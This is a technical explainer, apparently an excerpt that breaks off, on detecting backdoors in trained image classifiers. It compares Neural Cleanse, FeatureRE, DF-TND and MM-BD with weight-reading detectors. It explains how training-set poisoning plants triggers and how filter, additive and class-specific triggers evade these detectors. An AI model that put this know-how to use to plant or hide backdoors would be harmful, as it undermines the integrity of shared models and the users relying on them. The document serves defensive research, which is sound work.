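# Data-free backdoor detection: reading a network's weights (DQ) compared with gradient search (Neural Cleanse, MM-BD, FreeEagle)

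## Backdoored classifiers and the task of finding them after training

A backdoor makes a neural network give an answer chosen by an attacker when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network answers normally. Gradient-based detectors look for a backdoor's effects in a trained network by adjusting an input step by step and measuring how easily the network's answer changes to each possible class. Detectors that use parameter analysis never run the network; they look for traces of a backdoor by doing calculations on its weights.

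According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor attacks, a trigger that works on every class generally leaves a detectable signature in the weights of the last layer. (Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".) Most of the work concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

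### A yellow square on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the earliest demonstrations of a backdoored classifier, used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). Gu et al. planted the backdoor by training-set poisoning. They copied images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and changed the label on those copies to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the clean and altered images together.

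On clean signs the poisoned network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honest baseline. It took 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square for speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They removed the note afterwards.)

Ordinary training on the poisoned data is enough to implant the backdoor. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the detector of that name, explains why the network learns the trigger so readily. The features of a real class vary from picture to picture with viewpoint, distance and light, whereas the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, so the network overfits to it.

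Testing a downloaded classifier's accuracy on held-out images doesn't reveal a backdoor, because those images are clean and the model classifies them about as well as a normal one would. When Gu and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for some versions of the attack it fell.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly and deliberately so that an untampered network misreads them. According to the *Neural Cleanse* paper (Wang, Yao and colleagues), an adversarial change works on one image but fails on others, and it requires no tampering with the model. Universal adversarial patches are an exception to the first difference, because they fool a clean network on many images. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues,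 2020) compares them to a "ghost" backdoor, though an attacker can't choose what such a patch looks like, and it usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger. A detector therefore has to tell the weak spots of a clean network from planted backdoors.

*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks through the model itself, software libraries, individual neurons and hardware, as well as through poisoned data. Some attackers flip a few bits of a model already in use, or write new weights into it directly, without any training.

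### Targets and triggers

In an all-to-one attack, the network assigns any input that carries the trigger to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target. For example, Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to label a triggered *i* as *i* + 1. A class-specific attack works only on inputs from chosen source classes, and the network still classifies triggered inputs from other classes correctly.

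Class-specific attacks take more effort to build. *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. The attacker relabels triggered images from the source classes as the target class and adds "cover samples", which are triggered images from other classes that keep their true labels. Training on the cover samples forces the network to ignore the trigger outside the source classes, which weakens the link between trigger and target and makes the backdoor harder to find. An attacker might also want the restriction because it limits who can use the trigger. In a face-recognition system, for example, it keeps strangers who discover the trigger from using it.

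Triggers come in many forms, and four recur throughout the literature:

- A patch replaces some pixels. With a mask m that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p, where p holds the patch's colours.
- A blended trigger mixes a faint pattern t into the picture: x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·t. Fu and colleagues set α to 0.2 in their experiments.
- A warping trigger bends the image slightly and pastes nothing in.
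- A sample-specific trigger differs for each image. A second network usually generates it, and the trigger made for one picture does not work on another, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, note in presenting their detector.

This variety is a problem for any detector that tries to rebuild the trigger, since it must assume what a trigger looks like. Earlier methods assumed a fixed pattern of pixels and missed triggers such as a change of image style. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) therefore proposed FeatureRE, a detector that searches the network's internal features, where very different triggers can have similar effects.

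### Inside a classifier

A classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers output by the layer below (the activations), multiplies them by weights, adds biases and passes the sums through a non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are the model's parameters.

It helps to cut the stack in two. The feature extractor, or backbone, turns an image into a vector of activations called the latent features, h. The head turns h into one score per class. Often the head is just the final layer, which holds one row of weights w_i and one bias b_i for each class i and computes

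z_i = w_i·h + b_i

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The score z_i is the class's logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

The final layer holds a small share of a network's parameters. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, has 512 latent features. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, its final layer has 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights and ten biases, while the whole network has millions of parameters. The deeper ResNet-50 has 2,048 latent features, so its final layer has 20,480 weights for the same ten classes.

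What does a trigger look like from up here? Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks that fired only when the trigger was in the picture. More generally, whatever the trigger does to the pixels, it reaches the final layer as a shift in the latent features, from h to h + δ. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, where they present a detector called DFBScanner, write the condition for a successful attack on target class t as

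(w_t − w_j)·h + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ, for every other class j

where Δ is a positive margin. Take a stop sign with the yellow square on it, and let j be the stop class. The first term is negative, because the picture still has all the features of a stop sign. The other two terms must outweigh it, and training can bring that about by changing the target's weights, its bias or both. Parameter analysis looks for these changes.

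Training reduces a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is −log p_y for an image with label y. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Backpropagation computes it in one sweep from the output back to the input, and each training step moves every parameter a little way against its gradient. In the final layer, the gradient for row w_i is (p_i − y_i)h, where y_i is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, so a step on an image with label t adds a positive multiple of h to w_t. Each poisoned stop sign therefore adds a positive multiple of its h to the speed-limit row.

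Gradient-based detectors also use backpropagation, but they keep the parameters fixed and adjust the input or the activations at an intermediate layer. Each search takes many steps, each step needs a forward and a backward pass, and usually every class needs its own search, so these passes take up most of the running time. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) presents HTell, a detector that falls between reading weights and gradient search because it runs random latent vectors forward through the head but computes no gradients.

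### What the defender has, and what the defender wants to know

Post-training detection starts from a finished model. Typically someone has downloaded a classifier and has its architecture and weights but not its training images. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know whether there was an attack, knows nothing about the trigger and has no training set. The defender also has no clean classifier for the same task, because anyone who had one could use it instead.

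Other researchers assume a different defender. For Fu and colleagues, it is the maintainer of a model-sharing site, who must screen uploads that often arrive without any test images. Even substitute images may be hard to find for a model that diagnoses a rare disease. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) assume the defender lacks computing power as well as data, reasoning that a customer who had to outsource the training can't run a compute-heavy inspection either. Later papers call their detector DQ. The Neural Cleanse defender has both a set of correctly labelled images and access to graphics processors.

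A detector is data-free if it uses no real or surrogate images on the model under inspection. Several data-free detectors still need reference models, which the defender trains to set a threshold.

A defender can also clean the training data, if it is available, or screen inputs once the model is in service. Fu and colleagues object that screening inputs means running a model before knowing whether it is safe, a risk that a maker of self-driving cars may refuse to take.

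The defender needs to find out whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, which class is the target. Knowing the target helps a user who can't replace the model decide how far to trust it, since its predictions of the other classes may be sound. It also allows a repair to concentrate on the target.

Researchers evaluate detectors by their true positive rate (TPR), the share of backdoored models flagged, and their false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean models flagged by mistake. A stricter threshold lowers both, so neither rate means much alone. Even a low FPR can produce many false alarms on a platform that receives many models. If 20 of 10,000 uploaded models had backdoors, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% would flag 19 of the 20, along with 499 clean models.

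The TPR also depends on what counts as a successful detection. The MM-BD experiments counted a detection only if the detector also identified the correct target class. BARBIE classifies the model as backdoored or clean without identifying a target class, so its TPR measures success at an easier task.

Many detectors look for an outlier among the classes. They compute one number per class, such as the size of the smallest trigger that works or the average weight in the final layer, and check whether one class stands far apart from the rest. In a clean ten-class model the ten numbers should be fairly close together, while in a backdoored one the target class's number should stand apart from a cluster of the other nine. An advantage of this method is that it compares classes within the same model, so it needs no outside reference.

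However, this idea depends on most classes being clean, which is not the case in an all-to-all attack. Ten classes are also a small sample for identifying outliers. And clean classes can stand out too. Fu and colleagues saw this with "cat" in a clean CIFAR-10 model because cats resemble dogs, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues warn that a badly unbalanced training set can also produce false alarms.

In the DFBScanner paper, Yu, Fang and colleagues sort earlier detectors by whether they need images and by whether they use gradients or only read parameters. With DFBScanner and HTell included, this grouping covers nine detectors. One of them, DF-TND, is an early data-free method that resembles Neural Cleanse but starts its search from noise.

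| Detector | Needs besides the model | What it computes | Names the target class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Correctly labelled clean images | Gradient search for the smallest trigger that sends images to each class | Yes |
| FeatureRE | Images | Gradient search for a trigger among the network's internal features | Yes |
| DF-TND | No images | Gradient search for trigger features, starting from noise images | Yes |
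| MM-BD | No images or reference models | Gradient search for the input on which each class beats the others by the widest margin | Yes |
| FreeEagle | No images; clean and backdoored reference models | Gradient search for a typical latent vector of each class, through the later layers only | Yes |
| BARBIE | No images; a few clean reference models | Gradient search for two sets of latent vectors per class, which it then sets against each other | No |
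| DQ | No images; a published statistical table can supply the threshold | Average final-layer weight of each class, then an outlier test | Yes |
| DFBScanner | No images; clean and backdoored reference models | Several statistics of the final layer's weights and biases | Yes |
| HTell | No images; clean and backdoored reference models | The head's responses to random latent vectors, without gradients | Yes |

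## Neural Cleanse: rebuilding the trigger from clean images

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2019) searches a trained model for its trigger. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. A small yellow square is enough to make a backdoored network read every picture as a speed-limit sign, while a clean network would do so only if the pictures were changed drastically. The defender can therefore measure, for each class, the smallest change that makes the network assign all images to that class, and look for a class that needs an unusually small change.

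Let δ_i be the size of the smallest change that moves images of every other class into class i, and let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger. For the target class t,

δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i, for every clean class i

The first half must hold if the trigger works, because the trigger is itself a change that sends every input to t. The second half assumes that an attacker wants a small trigger, so that nobody notices it, and that sending inputs to a clean class takes a much larger change.

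### The search for the smallest patch

The search works on two things at once. One is a mask m, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the other is a pattern Δ, with a colour for each pixel. Stamping them on a clean image x gives x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, the patch formula with the mask's values free to fall between 0 and 1. Those in-between values let gradients flow, so the search can shrink the mask a little at a time. For a candidate class y, the search solves

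minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|, across the clean images x

Here f is the network, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for the label y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, so a patch that fully overwrites a 4 × 4 square has size 16. Each step stamps the current mask m and pattern Δ on a batch of clean images, runs them through the network, and uses the gradient of the loss to update both.

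λ controls how heavily the search penalizes a large mask. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until it stops working, and if it is too low, the mask grows too large. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the stamped images are classified as the candidate class, then repeats the search for the next class.

This search finds a working trigger for every class, including the clean ones. Even clean networks have universal adversarial patches, and a large enough mask can nearly always reach the 99% target. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and the rebuilt triggers fooled clean and backdoored models alike more than 99% of the time. Because the success rate can't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, detection has to rely on the sizes of the masks.

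### From mask sizes to a verdict

To decide whether one mask is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Take the median of all the mask sizes, work out how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class with mask size s is then

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation for normally distributed data. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, since an unusually large mask only means that the class is hard to reach.

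Suppose a ten-class model yields these mask sizes: 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 79.5, and their median, the MAD, is 2.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 3.7. The tenth class gets an index of 79.5 / 3.7, or about 21, far past the threshold. No other class gets above 1.5, so the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor targeting the tenth class.

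Neural Cleanse uses the median and the MAD because the outlier barely changes them, whereas it would distort the mean and standard deviation. In this example, the mask of 20 lowers the mean to 92 and raises the standard deviation to about 25, so it lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean.

However, when the clean classes have masks of similar size, the MAD is very small, so even a modest difference produces a large anomaly index. If the tenth mask had been 85 instead of 20, its index would still be 3.9, and the defender would flag a class whose mask is only 15% smaller than the others.

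An index above 2 is also weaker evidence of a backdoor than it seems. In a normal distribution, fewer than 5% of values have an index above 2, counting both ends, which is why Wang and colleagues attach a probability of 95% to an outlier. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) wrongly treats that figure as the probability that the model is backdoored. The test runs on every class, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of classes. If the mask sizes of a clean ten-class model were independent and normal, at least one would fall past the threshold on the small side about one time in five.

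### The first tests, and some harder ones

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They built four of the backdoored models with the BadNets method, using a white trigger square that covered about 1% of the picture. One recognised handwritten digits (10 classes), one recognised German traffic signs (43 classes), and two recognised faces (65 and 1,283 classes). Another group had backdoored the other two, both face-recognition models with 2,622 classes, using triggers that covered 7% of the picture.

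All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. The results were about as good when the search used half of the test images instead of the training set. But Neural Cleanse sometimes also flagged classes other than the target, including 23 in the 1,283-class face model and one in one of the 2,622-class models.

In the four BadNets models, the rebuilt triggers appeared in the same corner as the originals and were somewhat smaller, at 12 versus 16 for the digits and 171 versus 576 for one of the face models. In the two ready-made models, they appeared elsewhere in the image and were far smaller, at 311 versus 3,481 in one case. The search looks for the smallest trigger that activates the backdoor, so its result can differ from the attacker's trigger.

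Neural Cleanse also tested harder cases. Replacing the white square with random colours didn't help the attacker avoid detection, but enlarging it did. On traffic signs, squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 picture needed masks as large as those of clean classes, and the index fell below the threshold. The largest trigger the method can detect depends on how hard the clean classes are to reach. The limit was 18% of the picture for digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces.

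Adding more targets also makes them harder to detect, since each extra small mask makes the others look less unusual. Detection on traffic signs became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still rebuilt the right trigger for every target. Only the outlier test failed, so Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the rebuilt triggers by eye.

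Other researchers got worse results even on small patches. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested Neural Cleanse on 85 backdoored and 85 clean models, most of them with small dots, crosses or triangles as triggers. It caught 48 of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 31 of the clean ones. On ImageNet photographs, where the trigger was a watermark, it caught 4 of 15. The researchers were comparing Neural Cleanse with their own detector, which used two to five images per class, far fewer than the full training set used in the original experiments.

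### Triggers that no small patch can imitate

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, overwrites pixels with the same colours in every picture, and works on images of all classes. An attacker can evade it by designing a trigger that breaks any one of these assumptions.

An additive trigger breaks the second assumption. It adds a fixed amount to the colours already in the picture, x′ = x + v, and may change just one pixel. Neural Cleanse can only move a pixel towards a fixed colour, so the shift, m(Δ − x), depends on the pixel's original value. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the trigger adds 0.3. A mask value of 0.375 with a white pattern raises a pixel of 0.2 by 0.3, but raises a pixel of 0.7 by only 0.11. The search may then have to increase the mask elsewhere to reach 99%, which would make the target class's mask less distinctly small than those of the other classes.

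A photo filter violates both of the first two assumptions. The vintage-style filter in the experiments of Fu and colleagues takes the square root of each pixel's red value, rescales it and leaves green and blue unchanged. It alters the whole picture, and the change to each pixel depends on that pixel's own colour, so no small mask with a fixed pattern has a similar effect.

Class-specific triggers break the third. The search must convert 99% of the images it is given, and those images come from all classes. If the attacker's trigger works only on cats, stamping it on a truck doesn't change the prediction, because the network learned from the cover samples to ignore it there. The mask has to grow until it converts the trucks as well, and it may then be as large as the mask of a clean class.

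Wang and colleagues anticipated this problem in the Neural Cleanse paper and proposed a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class. This worked in a test on digits with one infected pair. But a model with 43 classes needs 1,806 of these searches, compared with 43 in the ordinary version, which was already slow.

### Neural Cleanse in the FreeEagle experiments

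Fu and colleagues measured these limits on a much larger scale in 2023, when they needed baselines for FreeEagle. They used four combinations of network and data: a seven-layer network on handwritten digits (MNIST), VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet on traffic signs (GTSRB) and ResNet-50 on 20 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10 alone they trained 200 clean models, 200 backdoored models for each kind of all-to-one trigger and 180 for each kind of class-specific trigger, covering every pair of source and target.

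For each setting, Fu and colleagues picked 30% of the models at random and chose the lowest threshold that kept the FPR on those models at 5% or less. They scored the detector on the remaining 70% and averaged the results over ten splits. Neural Cleanse therefore used tuned thresholds instead of its standard threshold of 2. They also gave it the full training set.

The table gives the TPR of Neural Cleanse and of DF-TND, the early data-free detector. The FPR was 0.05 or less throughout.

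| Data and network | Detector | Patch, all-to-one | Blended, all-to-one | Filter, all-to-one | Patch, class-specific | Blended, class-specific | Filter, class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Neural Cleanse | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | DF-TND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | Neural Cleanse | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
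| | DF-TND | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | Neural Cleanse | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | DF-TND | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| MNIST, seven-layer network | Neural Cleanse | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| | DF-TND | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Neural Cleanse did well on all-to-one patches, the case it was designed for, with a TPR of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and no false alarms. Its TPR dropped to 0.13 with the filter and 0.07 with class-specific patches. The FPR was 0.05 in both cases, so flagging models at random would have been nearly as good.

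Neural Cleanse was surprisingly good at detecting models with blended triggers, catching 70% of them on CIFAR-10 and all of them on traffic signs. Mixing a faint pattern into a whole 32 × 32 picture at a strength of 0.2 corresponds to a mask of size 205, which is not small. The method probably worked because it doesn't have to rebuild the whole trigger. A fragment of the pattern may set off the backdoor, just as a mask of size 171 worked in place of a square of size 576 in the face model.

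Fu and colleagues also tested two more unusual triggers. One was a natural feature of the scene, a green meadow behind a sheep, and the other was a composite trigger, which puts features of two ordinary classes in the same picture. Neural Cleanse detected no backdoors with either trigger, and the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) lists composite triggers as a general difficulty for its successors too. When Fu and colleagues pooled all the attacks and clean models under a single threshold, Neural Cleanse had a TPR of 0.28.

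According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, trigger reconstruction methods still reached acceptable scores in more than half of the programme's test rounds, though they needed a lot of computing and careful tuning.

### FeatureRE: the same search among the features

FeatureRE (Wang and colleagues, 2022) also rebuilds a trigger, but searches for it deeper in the network. Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with six different backdoors, including patches, filters and warping, and examined the neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to each backdoor. In every case, those neurons took roughly the same values on most of the triggered pictures, whatever else the pictures showed, but not on clean pictures.

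If a few activations are fixed and the rest can vary, the possible activation vectors form a flat slice through the feature space. Wang and colleagues call this slice a hyperplane and write it as the set of all vectors a for which m·a = m·t. Here the mask m selects neurons instead of pixels, and t holds the values of those neurons when the trigger is present.

FeatureRE cuts the network at that layer, into a front part A and a back part B. For a candidate class y it solves

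minimise: ℓ(B((1 − m)·a + m·t), y), where a = A(x) for clean images x

The search takes the features of a clean image, overwrites a few of them with the suspected trigger values and checks whether the remaining layers classify the result as y. Activations don't have natural limits as pixels do, so an unconstrained search could settle on values that no real image produces. To prevent this, a small generator network F learns to alter the images themselves, and t must be the average of the masked features of F's altered images. The altered images must also look like the originals, their masked features must vary little from image to image, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the feature space.

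FeatureRE counts a model as backdoored if the rebuilt trigger converts more than 80% of the images within those limits, which is a simpler rule than Neural Cleanse's. FeatureRE doesn't compare classes, so having many targets doesn't hide any of them, and it reached 90% accuracy on all-to-all attacks.

On CIFAR-10, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each attack, its accuracy was 98% for patches, 93% for filters, 93% for warping and 95% for triggers that differ from image to image. In the same test, K-Arm, a detector that rebuilds triggers in pixel space as Neural Cleanse does, caught all 20 patch models and none of the 20 filter models. The comparison did not include Neural Cleanse itself. Average accuracy rose from 86.5% with a cut at the ninth layer to almost 95% with a cut at the last convolutional layer, where the trigger's features are easier to tell apart from the picture's.

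FeatureRE still needs correctly labelled clean pictures, about ten per class. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer, which Wang and colleagues put down to overfitting.

### DF-TND: starting from noise

Two years before FeatureRE, the researchers who had tested Neural Cleanse on 170 models had already tried to do without pictures altogether. DF-TND (for "data-free TrojanNet detector") starts from a seed image, which can be random noise. It also searches for a mask and a pattern to stamp on the seed, but it doesn't aim at any class. It maximises

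Σ_i w_i·r_i(x̂) − λ·|m|

where x̂ is the stamped seed and r_i(x̂) is the activation of neuron i just before the final layer, one of the latent features. The weights w_i are never negative and add up to one. The search adjusts them too, so that it can concentrate on the neurons that respond most.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a backdoored network has some neurons that a trigger can activate unusually strongly. Activating the neurons as strongly as possible should therefore recreate something like the trigger, even on a background of noise. In their pictures from backdoored ResNet-50 networks, the shape of the trigger appears, sometimes in a different place or colour. The pictures from clean networks look like random speckle.

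DF-TND then measures how much each class gained. With N seeds x_1 to x_N, the statistic for class k is

L_k = (1/N) Σ_i [z_k(x̂_i) − z_k(x_i)]

which is the average rise in the class's logit between the plain seed and the stamped one. If the logit for "speed limit" climbs by 8 on average while the other classes gain 1 or less, "speed limit" is probably the target. The detector flags any class whose L_k exceeds a threshold.

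Wang and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.99 on 10 backdoored and 10 clean models, using a thousand seeds per model. The AUC is 1 when every backdoored model ranks above every clean one and 0.5 when the ranking is random. Noise worked about as well as real pictures. The AUC fell to 0.70 for a weaker backdoor, where they poisoned only 0.5% of the training data and the trigger worked 30% of the time.

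The result didn't hold in the FreeEagle experiments. DF-TND detected 76% of the all-to-one patch models and 90% of the filter models with ResNet-50, but only 23% and 31% with GoogLeNet. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it detected none while wrongly flagging 2% to 4% of the clean models.

Fu and colleagues suggest that depth is the reason. DF-TND has to work backwards from activations to an image, and they think a deeper feature extractor gives back a better one. This fits the order of the results, since ResNet-50 has 50 layers, GoogLeNet has 22 and VGG-16 has 16. But the evidence is thin because each network ran on a different dataset. The ResNet-50 models also had larger images (224 × 224) and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Image size can't be the only reason, since DF-TND did well on the small CIFAR-10 images in its own paper, where the examples come from ResNet-50.

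The lack of a target class may also matter, because the search raises whichever activations are easiest to raise. If an ordinary feature, such as fur texture, is easier to excite than the trigger's neurons, the search raises the logit of a class the backdoor doesn't target, and the backdoor never shows up in L_k.

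## MM-BD: measuring how far each class can beat the others

DF-TND can work without images, but its search doesn't aim at any particular class. MM-BD (posted in 2022 and published in 2024 by Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Neural Cleanse) also starts from noise but runs a separate search for each class. Each search looks for the input on which that class beats all the others by the widest margin, without trying to reconstruct a trigger. If one class's widest margin is far larger than those of the other classes, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

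### The maximum margin

For an input x, let z_c(x) be the logit of class c. The maximum margin statistic of class c is

r_c = max over x of [z_c(x) − max_{k≠c} z_k(x)]

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes. If some input gives logits of 12 for "deer", 5 for "horse" and 3 for "frog", the margin of "deer" on that input is 12 − 5 = 7. The statistic r_c is the largest margin class c can have on any input.

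The search starts from an image of random pixels. At each step, it uses backpropagation to find how the margin changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the margin. It clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1, since the margin could otherwise keep growing. The search stops when a step changes the margin by less than one part in 100,000. Because it can end at a local maximum, Wang and colleagues repeat it from 30 random images per class and keep the largest result for each class, so a ten-class model takes 300 searches.

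The final image doesn't need to look like the trigger, and the detector discards it, so MM-BD needs no assumption about the trigger's form. A patch and a warp change a picture in very different ways, but both have to make the target's logit higher than the others.

### Why a trigger should widen the margin

According to Wang and colleagues, a network's overfitting to the repeated trigger boosts the target class's logit because some neurons that feed it respond unusually strongly. The overfitting also suppresses the logits of the other classes.

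The MM-BD paper tested the second effect on two CIFAR-10 networks, one clean and one with a single-pixel trigger that targets "deer". For each network, it searched for an input that raised the "deer" logit, without trying to lower the other nine. Those nine logits were still markedly lower in the backdoored network than in the clean one.

Maximising a single logit would make a poor detector, however. In a clean network for TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, an input that maximises the "plunger" logit also gets a high logit for "drumstick", probably because the two objects look alike, so the margin for "plunger" is small. Many classes have a similar class like this, so a class without one would look like an outlier. Maximising the margin directly avoids this problem because it steers the input away from drumsticks and gives most classes a fairly large margin.

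In a toy example, Wang and colleagues trained small networks on points in a plane, with 500 points in each of three classes, and added either 10 or 100 poisoned points labelled as class 3. The trigger worked 92% of the time with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. Class 3 had an abnormally large maximum margin in both cases, but it stood out more with 100.

### The trigger's own margin is at least 2τ

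The MM-BD paper also gives a short argument for a linear model, in which each logit is just z_c(x) = w_c·x. Suppose training has gone well enough that every training image, poisoned or not, gets its label with a margin of at least τ. Take a clean image x from class s. Then

w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ

Now let the attacker add a trigger v to the same image and label it t. The model has learned this image too, so

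w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels every term that contains x and leaves

w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ

If τ is 5, a stop sign scores at least 5 points higher for "stop" than for "speed limit", and the trigger has to put "speed limit" at least 5 points ahead. The trigger must therefore shift the margin by at least 10 on its own, while a clean training image only needs a margin of 5.

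This gives a lower bound on the trigger's margin but no upper bound on the clean classes' margins. Even in a linear model, a clean class could reach a margin of 3τ on some artificial input. The lower bound also compares the target only with the source classes. In an all-to-one attack those are all the other classes, but if the attacker poisons only stop signs, the argument doesn't show that the trigger favours "speed limit" over "warning".

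In a deep network the logits for x + v are not the sum of the logits for x and for v, so the terms in x no longer cancel. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, a follow-up by three of the MM-BD authors, give a first-order version:

v·∇(z_t − z_s)(x) > 2τ

Near a clean image x, the target class's lead over the source class rises steeply in the direction of the trigger. This holds only for triggers small enough for a linear approximation of the network to be accurate. It also describes the slope near real images, whereas MM-BD searches all possible images for the highest margin. The claim that the target class has the largest such margin in a deep network is empirical.

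### From ten margins to one p-value

The search leaves the defender with K margins, one per class. MM-BD sets the largest, r_max, aside and fits a Gamma distribution to the other K − 1. This distribution covers only positive numbers and has a longer tail on the right, which suits margins because they are always positive. Let H0(r) be the share of the fitted distribution that lies below r. The test computes

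pv = 1 − H0(r_max)^(K−1)

If the other K − 1 margins were independent draws from the fitted distribution, H0(r_max)^(K−1) would be the chance that all of them fall below r_max. So pv is the chance that at least one of them reaches r_max without a backdoor. If pv is below 0.05, MM-BD flags the model and identifies the class with the largest margin as the target.

A ten-class model with H0(r_max) = 0.999 has pv = 1 − 0.999^9 ≈ 0.009, so MM-BD flags it. With H0(r_max) = 0.98, pv is about 0.17 and the model passes, even though only 2% of the fitted distribution lies above its largest margin. MM-BD flags a ten-class model when H0(r_max) exceeds about 0.994, and a 200-class TinyImageNet model when it exceeds about 0.9997. The cutoff therefore rises with the number of classes, whereas Neural Cleanse uses a fixed threshold.

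In theory this gives a false alarm on 5% of clean models. On CIFAR-10 the rate was 11.3%, and the TPR was 91.3%. Wang and colleagues blame the small sample, since nine margins are too few to estimate the tail of a distribution well. Leaving out the largest value probably adds to the problem, because in a clean model r_max belongs with the other margins, and a fit without it makes the tail too thin. A threshold of 0.005 removed the false alarms and lowered the TPR to 82.3%, but a defender without clean reference models can't tell in advance how strict to make the threshold.

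The test also assumes a single target class. If there are two, the second one's margin goes into the fit and makes the first look less extreme. An all-to-all attack leaves no clean classes to fit, but the margins are still informative. Wang and colleagues compared the margins of ten all-to-all models trained on CIFAR-10 with those of ten clean models. The area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 0.25 was 0.247, out of a maximum of 0.25. But using the margins this way requires a threshold from outside the model.

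### The 2022 to 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD with a different network for each of four datasets: ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, VGG-16 for CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), ResNet-34 for TinyImageNet and MobileNet for German traffic signs. They used five triggers:

- a chessboard pattern that brightens every other pixel by 3/255 of the full range
- a single pixel brightened by 75/255
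- a 3 × 3 patch of random noise (5 × 5 on TinyImageNet)
- a 3 × 3 patch of one colour
- a 3 × 3 noise patch blended in at a strength of 0.2

The first two triggers are additive. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD planted each trigger with a single source class and with all nine non-target classes as sources, and trained 30 models for each of the ten combinations.

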